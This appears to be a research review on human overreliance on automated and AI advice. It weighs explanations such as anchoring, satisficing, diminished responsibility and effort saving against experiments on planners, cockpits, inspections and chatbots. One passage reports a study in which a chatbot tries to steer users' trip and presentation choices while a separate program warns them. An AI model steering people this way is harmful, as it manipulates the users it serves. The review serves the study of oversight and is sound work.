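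This measure has a weakness, because people were asked about the outcome but scored on whether the plan was correct. The plan for paying a credit card bill was flawed, but the assistant still got the right result 78% of the time when working alone. People who trusted that plan were mostly right about the outcome, but He and colleagues counted them as wrong. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant working alone got the right result only 6% of the time because it tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary. The currency task is better evidence, since the flaw in its plan made the result wrong every time.

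Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and 10 to 13% of them got a correct result. But their edits also lowered the average quality of the three correct plans from the full 5 points to between 4.3 and 4.8. When the assistant worked without supervision, it set the alarm correctly for 95% of people who could not edit the plan and for only 75% of those who could. People who could edit were also less confident in the plans and found the work more mentally demanding.

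Involvement therefore helped only where people noticed something that needed fixing. Similarly, correcting the assistant's actions along the way clearly improved results only for the trip to Japan, where the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23% among people using the original plan.

One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", which is close to a description of satisficing. The same person had found the planning very challenging, so the effort of making changes may also have lowered their threshold for accepting a plan. He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how the plans looked. A researcher could test it by showing the same flawed plan to some people in polished form and to others in rough form. The experiment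 also had no group that planned without the assistant, so it does not show whether people would have judged the plans better after making their own. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes like the one in the currency plan, but the mistakes they do make may be just as hard to see.

### Does revising a plan make it look better?

People seem to do better when they can check a plan line by line. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, a preliminary study, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Some plans came from a conventional search program and were always correct. Others came from the language model GPT-4o, and half of these were wrong. People judged two plans of each kind, and they were right about GPT-4o's basic plans 76% of the time, an average of 1.52 out of two. Accepting every plan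 would have given them 50%. Readers of these plans can follow the robot from room to room and notice when it picks up a ball that isn't there, whereas the fault in the currency plan was visible only to someone who remembered that each step allowed one action.

In another version, people could have GPT-4o rewrite the plan from either of two lines. Because the same model did the rewriting, the new plan was not necessarily better. Average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the basic plans, while correct decisions fell from 1.52 to 1.38 out of two. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that revision raises trust without helping people judge plans. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have looked at the new plan less critically because they assumed the planner would correct itself. If so, revision can make a plan seem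 good enough to accept without improving it.

The timing of the decisions makes these comparisons less reliable. People decided on the basic plans before learning whether they were correct, but decided on the revised plans only after the rewrite. In a further version, GPT-4o's plans came with explanations, written by the experimenters, that told people whether the plan was right. People decided after reading them, and correct decisions rose to 1.76 out of two, a statistically significant gain. The gain is therefore poor evidence that explanations help people find a plan's flaws themselves.

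## Do people feel less responsible for the decision?

A reviewer may also check a plan less carefully because the decision does not feel like hers. If the ward manager approves the program's plan and Saturday goes badly, she may blame the program. "Responsibility" can mean three things here, and each could affect how carefully she checks the plan.

Causal responsibility is how much her choice affects the outcome. If the program is right on 99 weekends in 100, her check rarely changes anything, so she has less reason to spend time on it. Low felt responsibility may make her check less because she sees herself as passing on the program's decision. Low accountability may make her check less because nobody will ask her to justify the decision, or because anyone who asks will accept "the program recommended it" as an answer.

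A manager who approves every plan without reading it has almost no causal responsibility, but the hospital can still hold her accountable, and she may feel guilty when a plan fails. If the hospital starts reviewing her decisions, she becomes more accountable, but she may still think of the plans as the program's.

### Making people answer for their decisions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability makes people check an automated aid more carefully. Students flew simulated flights with a computer aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that the accountable students had to justify their strategies and results.

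The students were held accountable for different things. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for how fast they responded, or for how well they kept the aircraft on target, did not bring the same benefit. This makes sense if people attend to whatever they expect to be asked about. If the hospital reviewed only how quickly the ward manager filled gaps in the rota, she would have a reason to accept the program's plan sooner.

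Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, also found a benefit from accountability. They had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

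Lerner and Tetlock (2003) reviewed research on judgment in general and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. In an earlier review, they had found that accountability helps most when people learn before deciding that they will be held accountable and do not know who their audience will be. A ward manager who knows that her director chose the scheduling program may find it safest to agree with the program, because she would have to defend any departure from it.

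Most of these experiments also had a researcher in the room, so people may have worked harder because someone was watching. Wilkins (2019) removed the researcher in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half heard that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, Wilkins's measure of accountability. Expecting an interview may have changed what people did without changing how accountable they felt, although the question may also have been a poor measure. Hearing that nobody was collecting data could also have made the other group try less hard.

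### Professional pilots

Airline pilots responded differently from students. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described a similar pattern among students and pilots who saw themselves as accountable.

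One likely reason for the difference is that pilots already answer to their airline, the regulator and their passengers, so a researcher's request to justify a simulated flight adds little, while students taking part for course credit normally answer to nobody for their performance. If this explanation is right, a hospital that already reviews staffing decisions closely would gain little from another review.

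The finding about pilots' own sense of accountability is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers did not assign that attitude at random and looked for its effect only after seeing the results. Pilots who feel accountable may also be more conscientious or know the aircraft better, and either could explain why they checked more. Having just checked everything may also make pilots more willing to say they feel accountable.

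### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

People often put less effort into a task when they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. It tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a co-worker is good at the job, and when one person's work duplicates another's. At least the last two conditions apply when a person checks a reliable machine's output. Cummings suggests that people may treat the computer as another member of the group and shift responsibility onto it as they would onto a colleague.

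*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 students who looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. The experimenters staged the inspection so they could decide what the robot missed. It marked every defect in the first 240 images and missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

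Students who worked alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and students who worked after the robot found 3.30. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, apparently from a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers predicted the direction in advance, but the evidence for the difference is only moderate.

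The images were blurred except inside a small square that each student moved with the mouse, so the computer could record which parts of a board a student had uncovered. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image and took about the same time, starting at around 19 seconds per image and speeding up to around 11. Afterwards, both groups said they had put in a lot of effort, done a good job and felt responsible for the task. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups.

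The students who worked after the robot did not uncover less of each board, spend less time on it, or rate themselves as less responsible. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that they stopped searching early or felt less responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it uncovered, much like people who open the right data without taking it in.

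The ratings do not rule out a difference in felt responsibility. Each student answered only one question about it, and a small difference is easy to miss when most people in both groups agree strongly. Students may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they had left the work to the robot. The experiment also had too few participants to detect anything but large differences between the groups.

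Besides social loafing, the rarity of unmarked defects and less practice could each help explain the missed defects. Until the robot first failed, students who worked after it had seen no unmarked defects. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they work alone. The students who worked alone had also spent the first 240 images finding defects themselves, so they had more practice. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could include a group that works alone on boards with very few defects.

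Other studies give mixed results. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check chemical products one after the other, and found that the second person checked less over time if the first made almost no errors. In an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people filled gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. Those who worked with the robot tended to report the least effort, but they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes. *When robots reshape teams* (2026), a study of simulated search and rescue, found that people in teams with a robot had about the same mental workload as people in all-human teams. But people may also loaf with human partners, so this comparison cannot show whether they would have worked harder alone.

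### Adding a second person

If shared responsibility makes people check less, adding another person could make them check even less. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared 48 students flying a simulated aircraft alone with 48 two-person crews. Both crew members were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. The pilot also steered and pressed all the buttons, and the co-pilot worked on multiplication problems between checks.

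Adding a second person made no significant difference. Across the experiment, crews and individuals missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. A second person should have reduced the number of missed events. If each person independently missed 31% of them, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, and a crew would miss about 0.6 of the six.

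Social loafing could explain why this did not happen, because each person may have watched less closely while relying on the other. But the multiplication problems also took up the co-pilot's attention, and both people may have overlooked the same hard-to-notice events. The experiment did not measure how responsible each person felt, so we cannot tell which of these happened. The result does show that a hospital cannot assume a second reviewer will catch what the first one misses.

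### How much does the person affect the outcome?

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, proposed a way to measure causal responsibility. It uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes how uncertain an observer is about something. For a choice between two options, where p is the probability of one of them, the entropy in bits is:

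H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when both options are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain. The measure compares how uncertain the final choice is before and after an observer learns everything that came from the machine:

responsibility = H(final choice, given the machine's output) / H(final choice)

Suppose the program recommends borrowing nurses on half of all weekends and hiring agency staff on the other half. An observer who does not know the recommendation has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the manager will do. If the manager always follows the program, learning the recommendation removes all of that uncertainty, so her responsibility is 0. If she overrules the program on one weekend in ten, equally often in each direction, 0.47 bits remain, so her responsibility is 0.47. If she overrules it once in a hundred weekends, her responsibility is 0.08.

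The measure does not show how well a manager has checked the program's plans. A manager who decided by tossing a coin would score 1, because nobody could predict her choice from the program's recommendation. A manager who carefully examined 50 plans, found them all sound and accepted them would score 0. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so someone who almost always agrees with the program could score close to 0 even if she once prevented a disaster by rejecting its plan.

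In *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), Douer and Meyer compared this measure with how responsible people felt. Participants classified items with the help of automated systems that varied in accuracy. For each person, they calculated how much responsibility she would have if she made the best use of the system, measured how much she actually took on, and asked how responsible she felt.

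People's actual and felt responsibility both closely followed the calculated value. When a system was good enough that people had little to add, they contributed less and felt less responsible. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task overruled a much better system too often, which is the opposite of automation bias, and so took on more responsibility than they should have.

These results suggest that a low feeling of responsibility can be an accurate judgment. If the program plans rotas far better than the ward manager does, she is right to think that she contributes little. Making her feel more responsible could lead her to reject good plans. Douer and Meyer also warn that outsiders may overestimate a person's contribution. A hospital director who sees the manager's signature on a bad rota may blame her for a decision she had little chance of improving.

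### Does automation weaken the sense of control?

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing something by one's own action, and it is closely related to felt responsibility. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) measured this feeling in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, in which people supervised a simulated aircraft at several levels of automation. The levels ranged from people choosing and entering the manoeuvres themselves to the system doing nearly everything.

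The researchers asked people how much control they felt they had, and also measured this indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between a deliberate action and its result as shorter than it was. As automation increased, people reported less control and intentional binding weakened. Researchers disagree about how well intentional binding measures agency, but here it matched what people reported.

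People who hand over more of a task feel less in control of it because they do have less control. Berberian and colleagues did not test whether the same people became worse at catching the system's mistakes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a survey that comes closer to this question. It found that people's sense of agency in a self-driving vehicle had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. People do not always act as they intend, so the survey is only weak evidence of what they would do in an emergency.

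Cummings makes a stronger claim about weapons and medical systems, arguing that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the harm they cause. She supports this partly with Milgram's experiments from the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the other person, and 35% refused when they could not. These experiments varied the distance from the victim but did not test the effect of a machine proposing the action. The ward manager works among the patients a bad plan would harm, so this kind of distance is unlikely to explain why she accepts one.

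### Does feeling less responsible cause weaker checking?

The most direct evidence for a link comes from another experiment in Skitka's report. Eighty students watched gauges and a map while steering a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate. They still did better overall than students without the aid, because it was usually right.

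Afterwards, these students rated how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for watching the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings made more errors, with a correlation of about 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With 39 students, correlations this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

But the ratings came after the task, so the feeling may have followed from the behaviour. A student who stopped watching the gauges because she was busy steering could truthfully say afterwards that the aid had taken over that responsibility. It is also unclear whether students were describing how they felt or how they had divided up the work. Trust is another possible explanation, since students who believed that the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, with correlations of about 0.44 and 0.59.

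Research on human teams has the same difficulty. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* cites a study of 140 people in 32 teams, in which a weaker sense of responsibility helped explain why members of larger and more dispersed teams contributed less. But contributing little may instead have led people to feel less responsible for the result.

To test the causal claim, an experimenter has to change how responsible people feel without changing how much of the work they do. In one experiment on choosing job applicants, reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but learning about the system's errors did. The reminder may not have changed how responsible anyone felt, but the result still suggests that telling the ward manager "this is your decision" would do little by itself.

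The accountability experiments are better evidence that motives can affect checking, because the experimenters assigned accountability at random. Students who expected to justify their accuracy made fewer errors than other students with the same aid and information. However, a student may check more because she fears embarrassment, even if she still regards the decision as the computer's. The experiments therefore show that some people can check better when they have a reason to, but not that feeling less responsible made them check badly.

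Comparing people who see the machine's plan first with people who form their own judgment first would not settle the question either. A manager who writes her own plan before seeing the program's will probably feel more responsible for the final decision, but she will also have read the staff list, thought of alternatives and noticed which shifts are hard to fill. If she then catches a mistake in the program's plan, any of these could be the reason.

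## Are people saving effort?

A ward manager who feels fully responsible for the weekend may still decide that checking the program's plan isn't worth her time. On this account, she compares the loss a check could prevent with the verification cost, which is the time and mental effort the check takes. She checks the plan if:

chance that the plan is bad × chance that a check reveals it × loss from using a bad plan > verification cost

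Suppose a bad plan would lead to 300 minutes of phone calls and repairs for her over the weekend, and a check catches eight out of ten bad plans. If one plan in ten is bad, checking saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = 24 minutes on average, so a 15-minute check is worth making. The table changes one or two of these figures at a time.

| Situation | Chance of a bad plan | Loss from a bad plan | Average saving from a check | Verification cost | Worth checking? |
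|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekend | 10% | 300 min | 24 min | 15 min | Yes |
| Better program | 2% | 300 min | 4.8 min | 15 min | No |
| Better program, holiday weekend | 2% | 1,500 min | 24 min | 15 min | Yes |
| Ordinary weekend, slower check | 10% | 300 min | 24 min | 45 min | No |

A 15-minute check stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 6% of plans are bad. A manager who then stops checking will accept every bad plan, which is complete overreliance, but she will still spend less time on average than if she checked every plan.

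Finding a fault also creates work. If she needs 120 minutes to make a new plan, catching a bad one saves her only 180 minutes. On an ordinary weekend, the average saving falls from 24 minutes to 14.4, slightly less than the 15 minutes the check takes. She might then skip an easy check because rejecting the plan would be tiresome.

She can also miscalculate. If she believes that 5% of plans are bad when 10% are, she expects a check to save only 12 minutes and skips it. Or she may count only her own losses. If 180 of the 300 minutes fall on the surgical ward and she ignores them, she expects a check to save her less than ten minutes. In both cases, skipping the check is a sensible way to save effort by her own estimate, but the hospital would want her to check.

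The account assumes that people find thinking burdensome in itself, apart from the time it takes. In the six experiments in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010), people chose freely between courses of action that required more or less mental work, and they tended to choose the less demanding one. Kool and Botvinick (2014) cite this and related research for the view that people find mental control burdensome in itself and exert it reliably only when they have an incentive.

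### Checking an AI's route through a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of this account with AI advice. Its five studies, with 731 people, varied how hard a task was, how easily people could check the AI's answer, and how much a right answer paid. Earlier studies had mostly found that explaining an AI's answer did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use them.

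Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one was reachable from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit as soon as the maze appeared, so participants saw its answer before working out their own. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

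In the first study, 340 people worked on small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50) mazes. When shown only a suggested exit, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. The drawn path reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because following a line through a large maze takes much less effort than solving it from scratch.

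But the study did not show that the path helped more in large mazes than in small ones. The estimated benefit, in the statistical model's units, was 0.16 for small mazes, 0.92 for medium ones and 1.74 for large ones. That is the predicted order, but the plausible range for small mazes ran from about −1.7 to 2.2, which includes the estimate for large mazes. People accepted far fewer wrong suggestions in small mazes to begin with, so the path had few to prevent.

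In the second study, 170 more people saw the AI's path written as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path drawn, and the written path was no better than a suggestion without any path. In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. They hardly had to check anything, because the blue line showed where the mistake was. Both studies compared new recruits with earlier groups instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time, so differences between the groups could explain some of the results.

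The results for difficult mazes and written paths have another possible explanation. A person may accept a wrong exit to save the effort of tracing the path, or because she tries to trace it and loses her place. Both become more common as mazes get larger and explanations get harder to follow.

Varying the pay separates these two better, because it changes a person's motive without changing the maze. In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents per right answer. Everyone worked at both rates, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher one. So at least some of the overreliance at one cent must have come from people who could have done better by trying harder. A drawn path reduced overreliance in this study too.

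The fifth study estimated how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Seventy-six people chose between solving a maze with only a suggested exit for 100 credits and solving it with an explained suggestion for fewer credits, and the computer adjusted the lower payment after each choice. People gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 credits more for a drawn path than for a written one. A hundred credits in a medium maze were worth ten cents, so the difference between drawn and written paths came to about two cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues take these results as evidence that people weigh effort. But people earned credits only for right answers, so they may have given up pay to improve their chances of being right rather than to save effort.

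Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the drawn path to matter less to people who enjoy hard thinking (a trait called need for cognition), because these people would check the suggestion anyway. They found no such difference in large mazes. An exploratory analysis suggested one in medium mazes, where they had not predicted it.

A route through a maze is a simple plan that people can check unusually easily because they can see the walls. If the ward manager's program proposes two nurses whom the surgical ward can't spare, nothing on the screen shows the mistake, and she has to find out for herself how busy that ward will be. The maze results suggest that people will check a plan when doing so takes little effort, but many real plans are harder to check.

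### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Beck and colleagues varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion, rather than how much it took to check one. Half of the people reviewing the emissions figures had to find and enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the other half could move on.

People who had the extra work of entering a figure let more mistakes through, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). When Beck and colleagues accounted for people's attitudes, backgrounds and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but people who had to enter a figure still rejected fewer suggestions.

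A person who wants to avoid work would behave this way, because anyone who calls a figure wrong has to replace it. But some people may also have discovered, while looking for a replacement, that the AI's figure was right. That would explain why they changed fewer correct figures, but not why they accepted more wrong ones.

Beck and colleagues call the effect of the extra work a weak tendency, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better. However, they assigned the extra work at random, so they can be fairly confident that it caused the change. They could measure attitudes but not assign them, so sceptics may have differed from other people in ways that also helped them spot mistakes. They also had attitude measurements for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants.

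The cost-benefit account can also include attitudes. A sceptic expects more of the AI's figures to be wrong, so she has more to gain from checking them. If people work this way, they should also check more after seeing the AI make mistakes. But whether the first three suggestions were all wrong or all right made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. Either their expectations did not depend on the AI's record, or many had not noticed that the early figures were wrong.

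The type of mistake mattered far more than the extra work did. People caught 82% of figures with a spelling or digit error and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. Everyone could see these rules at the bottom of the screen, but applying them took understanding as well as effort. Effort may explain some of this gap, but many people probably looked at the figure and could not tell that it was wrong.

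Higher pay reduced overreliance among the maze solvers but not among Beck and colleagues' participants, perhaps because the maze bonus was worth much more. Maze solvers could earn 50 cents for each right answer. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, an average of about 7.5 pence per person for the whole task. They also suggest that people may already have been doing their best, in which case no bonus could have helped much.

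### Adopting a chatbot's answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o while solving seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

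In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot whenever they liked. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when set to give the wrong one.

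The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people who worked alone got more than half of the problems wrong, and many probably gave the same tempting answer the chatbot would have given. The drop of 14 percentage points in right answers is a better measure of the harm. That drop is calculated over all problems, including those on which people did not open the chatbot, so the harm was probably greater when they did open it.

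Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator, because the person stops evaluating the answer and treats it as their own. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should have some doubts about the result, but these people seem not to have thought they were taking a risk. However, if they believed the chatbot was nearly always right, checking would have seemed pointless, which fits the cost-benefit account. The experiment recorded their answers but not their reasoning, so its results can't show whether they surrendered or made a sensible decision based on a mistaken belief.

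The third experiment tested whether people do better when they have more to gain. Of 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. When the chatbot was wrong, these people rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also adopted more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they had not become suspicious of everything it said.

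Incentives and feedback did not make the chatbot's wrong answers less harmful, though. Everyone also tried one problem without the chatbot. Without incentives, 42.4% of people got that problem right, while only 30.7% of answers were right when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of about 12 percentage points. With incentives and feedback, the figures were 64.2% and 45.5%, a gap of about 19 points. People became better at solving the problems with or without the chatbot, and some of them probably rejected its wrong answers because they had solved the problem themselves.

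The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the money, because the same people received both pay and feedback. Pay makes a mistake more costly and feedback shows people how often the chatbot is wrong, so either could make checking seem more worthwhile. Feedback may also have taught them that the obvious answer to these problems is usually wrong.

In the first experiment, people who enjoy hard thinking consulted the chatbot less often, which gives some support to the effort account. But once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it. Trust in AI predicted both consulting and following. Avoiding effort may therefore help explain why people consult a machine, while trust explains more of whether they follow its answer. The ward manager doesn't choose whether to consult the program, because its plan appears automatically.

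A 2026 study from the MIT Media Lab suggests that people may respond better to help that takes little effort. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. People who received no warning followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. When a separate program warned them as the steering happened, they followed 53.7%. People who also had to write a reply to each warning followed 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either other figure. People rarely flagged the steering even when warned, so the warnings may have made them more cautious without helping them see what was wrong.

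### Does time pressure make people rely more on the machine?

If people follow a machine to save effort, a tight deadline should make them follow it more, since they have less time to check its plan. The evidence is mixed.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 study by Rice and Keller that found the expected pattern. People with enough time often ignored the advice of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the advice and did as well as the aid or better. Relying more on the aid improved their results because its advice was good.

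In a 2022 study of time pressure, Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage, and gave some of them an automated aid. Less time never improved overall performance. People with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, so the deadline clearly did not make them hand over the decision completely. The aid made up for the effects of time pressure only when people got its advice after making their own assessment.

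Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per problem and the others as long as they liked. The deadline reduced the share of right answers on problems without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people under time pressure consulted the chatbot about as often as the others (on 50% of problems, compared with 54%) and adopted its wrong answers about as often (72% of the time, compared with 75%). They adopted its right answers less often (67%, compared with 80%), though Shaw and Nave counted any problem a person didn't finish in time as wrong. In Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathologists, a countdown made the errors that followed wrong advice larger but no more frequent.

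These experiments may disagree partly because following a machine also takes time. A person can read a one-word recommendation about a suitcase almost instantly, but to use a chatbot she has to open it, type a question and read the reply. If she has only 30 seconds, this can take as long as working on the problem herself. The effort account predicts that a deadline will increase reliance only if it makes checking harder without also making the machine harder to use.

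A deadline is also an imperfect test of whether people are saving effort, because it can stop them from checking even when they want to. If the ward manager has two minutes before the shift ends, she may accept the program's plan although she would willingly have spent 15 minutes checking it. Changing what people earn for a right answer is a more direct test of their willingness to check.

### A rival explanation or a cause behind the others?

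Saving effort could be behind each of the other four explanations. A person may adjust too little from the machine's plan because each further step takes thought. She may stop looking for data because opening another file takes time, as when students in the life-support simulation skipped the slow test actions. Under the stopping rule, she accepts a worse plan when making another one takes a lot of effort. And if she feels less responsible, she counts less of the possible loss as her own, so she has less to gain from checking.

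Saving effort is therefore compatible with these explanations. Truncated search, for example, describes what a person does, while effort is one possible reason she does it. A designer still needs to know the reason. If the manager ignores the surgical ward's admissions list because it takes ten minutes to find, a link beside the plan could solve the problem. But if the plan has drawn her attention elsewhere, she may not use the link.

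The other explanations can hold even when people aren't saving effort. The chess players who had found the smothered mate kept looking for a faster one and still missed it. People's estimates moved towards the number from the wheel of fortune even when they earned money for accuracy, and giving an estimate near that number saved them no obvious work. In the life-support simulation, 11 of the students followed a wrong diagnosis after opening every reading they needed.

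Results like these count against effort as the main cause, provided that the remaining work really was small. So would evidence that people kept accepting wrong plans when checking took almost no effort and they had a lot to lose, or that better pay made them spend longer on the plan without finding more of its faults. Instead, easier checks and higher pay each reduced overreliance in the maze experiment. But the effect of a 50-cent bonus is weak evidence of how people behave when the stakes are very high, and mazes lack the hidden faults that made the rule-breaking emissions figures so hard to catch.

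A defender of the effort account can always answer that thinking about the readings was too much effort for the students, or that the bonus was too small. The account then fits any result, so it explains nothing. To avoid this, researchers have to measure how much effort checking takes separately from whether people check. Vasconcelos and colleagues came close by estimating what people would give up for an easier check, but they compared averages across types of maze and explanation. A stricter test would be whether the individuals who give up the most to avoid effort also accept the most wrong suggestions.

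## How can an experiment tell these explanations apart?

In a hypothetical experiment, ward managers accept 50% of wrong staffing plans when they see the program's plan first and 20% when they make their own first. All five explanations predict a gap like this. The managers may have adjusted too little from the plan, stopped looking too soon, found the plan good enough, felt that the decision was not theirs, or avoided the work of checking. The gap would show that seeing the plan first does harm, but we couldn't tell from it which of these causes the harm.

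Collins (*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the student-prediction experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. They could observe only whether a person disagreed with the AI. A person who starts from the AI's prediction and adjusts too little will often agree with it, but so will a person who defers to the AI unless she sees a clear reason not to. Collins also points out that in the larger experiment, conditions that made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones. Researchers therefore need to include right plans as well as wrong ones, because a change that makes people reject more of both may only have made them more suspicious.

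*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) maps how a computer could lead someone to miss a problem. It covers tools that alert people to possible problems, not tools that propose plans, and its main example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A radiologist who uses this software may search the image less thoroughly. She may treat the lack of a mark as evidence that there is no cancer, although the designers did not intend the marks for diagnosis. Or she may demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient whose image has no marks. The paper traces these behaviours to causes such as time pressure, trust, too many false marks, and handing responsibility to the tool.

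Alberdi and colleagues wanted to stop designers from fixing one cause and ignoring the rest. For example, a designer might require radiologists to record a provisional decision before they see the marks, hoping to make them search more thoroughly. This would achieve little if most missed cancers came from radiologists demanding stronger signs, and the extra step could do harm by adding to time pressure. The map lists possible causes but does not show how much each contributes, and Alberdi and colleagues say it is probably incomplete.

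### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how acceptance of wrong plans should change if one explanation were the only cause. These are predictions from the explanations, not experimental results.

| Change | Anchoring | Truncated search | Satisficing | Weaker felt responsibility | Saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes for the reviewer | Little change | Falls a little | Falls a little | Falls a little | Falls a lot |
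| Cheaper checking | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls a lot |
| All data already on one screen | Little change | Falls a lot | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| A second, better plan on offer | Final plan moves towards both | Falls a lot | Depends on which plan comes first | Little change | Little change |
| Personal sign-off | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls a lot | Little change |
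| Plan known to be random | Pull remains | Falls | Remains if the plan looks good | Falls a lot | Falls a lot |

An experiment can make the same information easier to check, for example by having the surgical ward's admissions list open in one minute instead of 15. This should help a manager who was avoiding the wait, but not one whose attention the plan had drawn elsewhere. Putting all the data on one screen would help both. If managers still accept the wrong plan with the list in front of them, it can't be because they didn't open the file, though they may have stopped reading.

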